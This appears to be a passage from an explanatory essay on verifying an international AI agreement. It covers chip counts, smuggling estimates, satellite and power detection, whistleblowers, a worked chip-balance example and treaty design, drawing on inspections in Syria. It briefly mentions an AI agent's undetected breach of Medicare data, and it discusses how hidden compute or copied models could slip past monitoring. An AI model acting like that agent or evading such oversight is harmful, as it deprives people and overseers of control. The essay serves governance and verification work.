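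It would do much less about a company that never looked, or that looked and said nothing. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Services Australia could search its own logs for traces of the agent, but for 84 days nobody there knew there was a reason to.

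## Looking for AI chips, data centres and training runs that were not declared

To find something like the Medicare breach when nobody reports it, a regulator or treaty body needs evidence from someone other than the party responsible for declaring it. For AI, that evidence could come from chip makers, customs offices, satellites, electricity suppliers, banks, intelligence agencies or employees.

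*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that are already outside them. It compares eight proposals and finds that they focus mostly on monitored sites. It expects the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

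### Counting chips at the factory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body with access to these companies' records could learn how many AI chips exist without asking the countries that bought them. In Syria, by contrast, the material balance depended largely on production totals that Syria itself supplied.

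Outsiders don't have those records, so they estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, works mostly from revenue because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. It also compares its totals with the supply of components, which means guessing how many chips each silicon wafer yields and converting inventories that companies report in dollars. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract one company's chips from a category of other owners. The mistake had inflated its world total by about 5 per cent, or a million H100-equivalents. (The H100 is a chip by Nvidia, the leading designer, and researchers use it as a yardstick for other chips.)

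According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Most of these remaining chips are probably doing ordinary work. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of them, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

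Another check is to estimate how much computing a country uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the work that China's AI industry does and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The day before, a colleague had reached 2.7 million by counting shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the later estimate's author already knew the earlier figure and admits to a lot of guesswork.

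### Customs records and smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed is the best available test of how well outsiders can trace chips that someone is hiding.

Both the exporting and the importing country should record a shipment, so a mismatch between their records can expose a missing or false entry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

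Trade figures can be badly wrong even when nobody is smuggling anything. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States should import about 15 per cent of the world's chips. Its official chip imports are only 3 per cent of the world total, presumably because most chips arrive inside other products.

Customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports a jump in Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia, which reached $1.87 billion in March 2025. A computer system need not contain an AI chip, and Malaysia may have been equipping its own data centres. Investigators can use a surge like that to decide where to look, but they can't infer from it what they will find.

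Records of individual shipments are more reliable but cover far less. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched government, trade and company records and identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million, which is under half a per cent of the Malaysian mismatch alone. The group thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

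Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, including those that went undetected. Indictments and press reports to the end of 2025 describe diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch adjusted this total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, then combined the result with an estimate of sales on China's grey market. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

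The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose investigators have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips that reached China. If they detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 250,000, but if they detect 10 per cent, it is 2 million. Epoch treats both rates as possible and takes about 25 per cent as its midpoint, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

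Other estimates don't narrow the range much. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Another estimate that Epoch cites, of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch based much of its own grey-market model on the CNAS method. Because the three estimates share so much, they could all be wrong even if they agree.

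### Satellites and electricity

Satellite images can reveal a building but not the number of chips in it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 large American sites, compiled from satellite images, permits and other public sources. The sites held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In December Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The researchers found some sites by luck, coming across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while looking for one of Meta's.

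Outsiders can identify the owners of nearly four fifths of the world's AI chips, but can locate the buildings that hold only about half of its AI computing power. Most of the other buildings are missing from Epoch's data because it started with the largest American sites and is still adding others, not because they are secret. Coverage of China is thinner, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the public figures on Chinese AI systems as a lower bound.

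Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in these images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed the four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better with smaller sites, but 10 megawatts is a reasonable estimate of the size below which public methods become unreliable.

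A treaty body would also need methods that every member could check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, which has a similar model, sells its results and keeps the model private.

Electricity records can reveal a site that draws a lot of power day and night. An estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. This is probably an undercount, but inspectors could check a list of that length. The records would also turn up other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these in the United States alone, some drawing far more than 10 megawatts. The records belong to the electricity supplier, so outside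 inspectors would usually need its cooperation.

### Banks, spies and employees

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips, or about $34,000 per chip. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost $1.7 billion, and a payment of that size should attract a bank's attention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that governments require banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, then compare the reports with customs data. It cites a bribery case in which one bank's report led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. It is unclear how many hidden chip purchases this would catch. Payment records also identify the buyer but may not show where the chips went.

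*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research seems harder for intelligence agencies to detect than the secret weapons programmes they have long searched for. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. Agencies would therefore have to rely more on informants and intercepted messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that other countries find such evidence hard to check. Governments might also hesitate to share it for fear of exposing their sources, as they did over Syria.

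Employees may be the best source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists some of the people a data centre depends on, including researchers, operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who maintain the cooling. If 100 people know about a hidden site, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

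1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

This assumes that they decide independently. Fear or loyalty could keep a whole workforce silent, and nobody can measure that in advance. But insiders and exiles have exposed programmes that formal checks missed. According to *Governing dual-use technologies*, defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, and an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

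### A chip balance

The material balance that inspectors used for nerve agent works for chips too. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose chip makers' records show that they shipped 1,000,000 chips to a country. The country declares 900,000 and shows that it has retired 50,000:

Unexplained chips = 1,000,000 − 900,000 − 50,000 = 50,000

Next, suppose the records have a standard error (the typical size of a mistake in the total) of 30,000 chips. The 95 per cent range for the number missing is then about −9,000 to 109,000. This range includes zero, so bookkeeping errors could explain the whole gap.

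The gap is still evidence of missing chips, because with errors of that size the records are about four times as likely to show 50,000 missing if 50,000 are missing as if none are. An observer who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the country was hiding 50,000 chips, rather than none, should raise that to about 31 per cent, which is enough to justify an inspection but not a penalty.

Better records would help a great deal. A gap of 50,000 chips would exceed three standard errors only if the standard error fell below about 17,000 chips, or 1.7 per cent of shipments. Epoch AI's correction in April 2026 was three times as large in percentage terms. The task also gets harder as the stock of chips grows. Epoch estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and a 3 per cent error on today's 20.2 million chips is already about 600,000 chips.

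If the 50,000 chips do exist, they matter. At 10^15 operations per second each and 40 per cent use, over 90 days they could perform:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The table compares this imaginary cluster with legal thresholds and with bans on training in several proposals, which Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| Threshold | FLOP | Time for 50,000 chips to reach it |
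|---|---|---|
| Ban in the draft superintelligence agreement | 10^24 | 14 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 6 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 58 days |
| Ban in two other proposals | 10^27 | 19 months |

Comparing the 90-day run with real models is harder because companies often keep their training figures private. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing used to train the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. Two more years at that rate would give about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for 2026, almost the same as the 90-day run. The largest real runs may use much more than this, but 50,000 missing chips would be enough for a serious project.

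They would have to be working together, though. Much of China's grey market deals in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, so a gap of 50,000 could mean one secret data centre or 500 small buyers. The balance would also not reveal a forbidden training run on declared chips. Inspectors would have to look for that in the site's logs and meter readings.

Megaspeed is a real example of a 50,000-chip gap. Epoch quotes a report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. A counting error is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a third of the stock, but the missing chips might have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not yet catalogued. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Epoch also estimates that the 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because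 most are newer models, so an inspector who only counted chips would underestimate their computing power.

### How far the comparison with Syria holds

Inspectors looking for AI chips would have some advantages over the OPCW's inspectors. Syria could buy many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from ordinary suppliers, whereas few companies can make an advanced chip. Even China depends heavily on foreign chips, and Epoch expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Inspectors could also look for the power that a large data centre draws around the clock, which a bunker full of empty bombs doesn't need.

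These advantages last only as long as dangerous models need many chips, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If the requirement halved every year (an invented rate), a task that needs 50,000 chips now would need about 1,600 after five years, far fewer than satellites can dependably find. The draft superintelligence agreement is meant to allow for this, and would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s. Such a low threshold makes sense if the danger is as great as its drafters believe, but public methods of detection cannot find groups nearly that small.

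A more basic difference is that AI models can be copied. When Syria destroyed 42 bombs in August 2026, inspectors could be sure those bombs were gone. If a company deletes a banned model in front of inspectors, it may still have a copy on another computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions joint monitoring of network traffic into and out of data centres, which could reduce the risk that someone moves a model improperly, but would not help with copies that left before the monitoring began.

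Computing, like chlorine, has lawful uses, so a hidden data centre may just be running a shopping website. An agreement could partly solve this by requiring countries to declare every large site, whatever its purpose. To prove a breach, inspectors would then need to show only that the site exists and that nobody declared it.

Chemists could link the sarin at Ltamenah to Syria's programme, but misuse of AI may leave no comparable sample to test. Investigators can't necessarily tell which model produced a fake video or malicious code, let alone where that model was trained. Computer logs are the closest equivalent to a chemical sample, but they help only if somebody has a reason to search them.

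### Design choices for an AI agreement

The easiest lesson to apply from Syria concerns wording. In that case, officials often left out the word "declared". An AI certificate could instead state which sites inspectors visited and when, how many chips they confirmed and how many remained unexplained. In the illustration, it would list 900,000 confirmed chips and a gap of 50,000, give or take 30,000. The main objection is that even an honest country's certificate would express some doubt, which opponents of the agreement would quote. That is a real drawback, but a clean certificate would do more damage if somebody later found the missing chips.

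Inspectors also need a way to enter undeclared sites, and someone has to use it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments strengthened it because Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a bomb. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear systems, but he could not have counted violations that nobody detected.

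Fear of finding nothing probably discouraged governments from requesting inspections of undeclared sites in Syria. An AI agreement could remove that fear by having inspectors choose a fixed number of undeclared sites to visit every year. Visits would then be routine rather than accusations, and finding nothing would not embarrass anyone. Inspectors would still need to make many visits, since a few random searches usually miss what is hidden.

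Baker roughly calculates that inspecting large-scale AI development would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The main objection is that inspections could expose secrets. The United States once rejected a plan for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because it might expose companies' proprietary information. Baker answers that nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear power facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But disclosing a data centre's location reveals much less than letting inspectors inside, where a spy might copy a model that cost billions. His answer therefore depends on inspection methods that protect such secrets, and much of the technology for them still needs development.

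An AI agreement could guarantee inspectors the private interviews they lacked in Assad's Syria. It could also guarantee informants a confidential way to contact the treaty body from abroad, and a safe place to live if they cannot go home. Informants could also receive rewards. An American programme for reporting securities fraud gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. If the treaty body collected no fines, its members would have to fund the rewards. Governments would object that rewards encourage employees to leak secrets and let rivals plant false reports. Accepting only reports of specific violations, and keeping them confidential, would reduce both risks but not remove them.

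An AI agreement should also reward members for admitting what they left out, since Assad's government gained little by doing so. The agreement could reduce the penalty for a state or company that corrects its declaration, and restore lost rights step by step as it does so. Some cheats would then escape full punishment. A more serious objection is that members might leave things out at first, knowing they could confess later and face only a small penalty. The reduction should therefore shrink over time and end once inspectors have asked about the missing item. Even a large reduction would not persuade a government that expects no real penalty for staying silent.

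That makes the penalty the most important and most difficult choice. Russia's veto protected Assad at the Security Council, which is also where the IAEA sends its most serious cases. Under an AI agreement, a penalty agreed in advance could take effect unless three quarters of members voted to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for challenge inspections. The obvious penalty is to cut off supplies of new chips and chipmaking machines, which only a few countries would have to enforce. Their companies would lose sales, and lawful users in the penalised country would lose computing power.

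The main objection is that the strongest countries may refuse to join on those terms. A chip embargo would also do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Exempting the leading powers might persuade them to sign, but it would restore the veto for the countries whose veto does the most harm. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.
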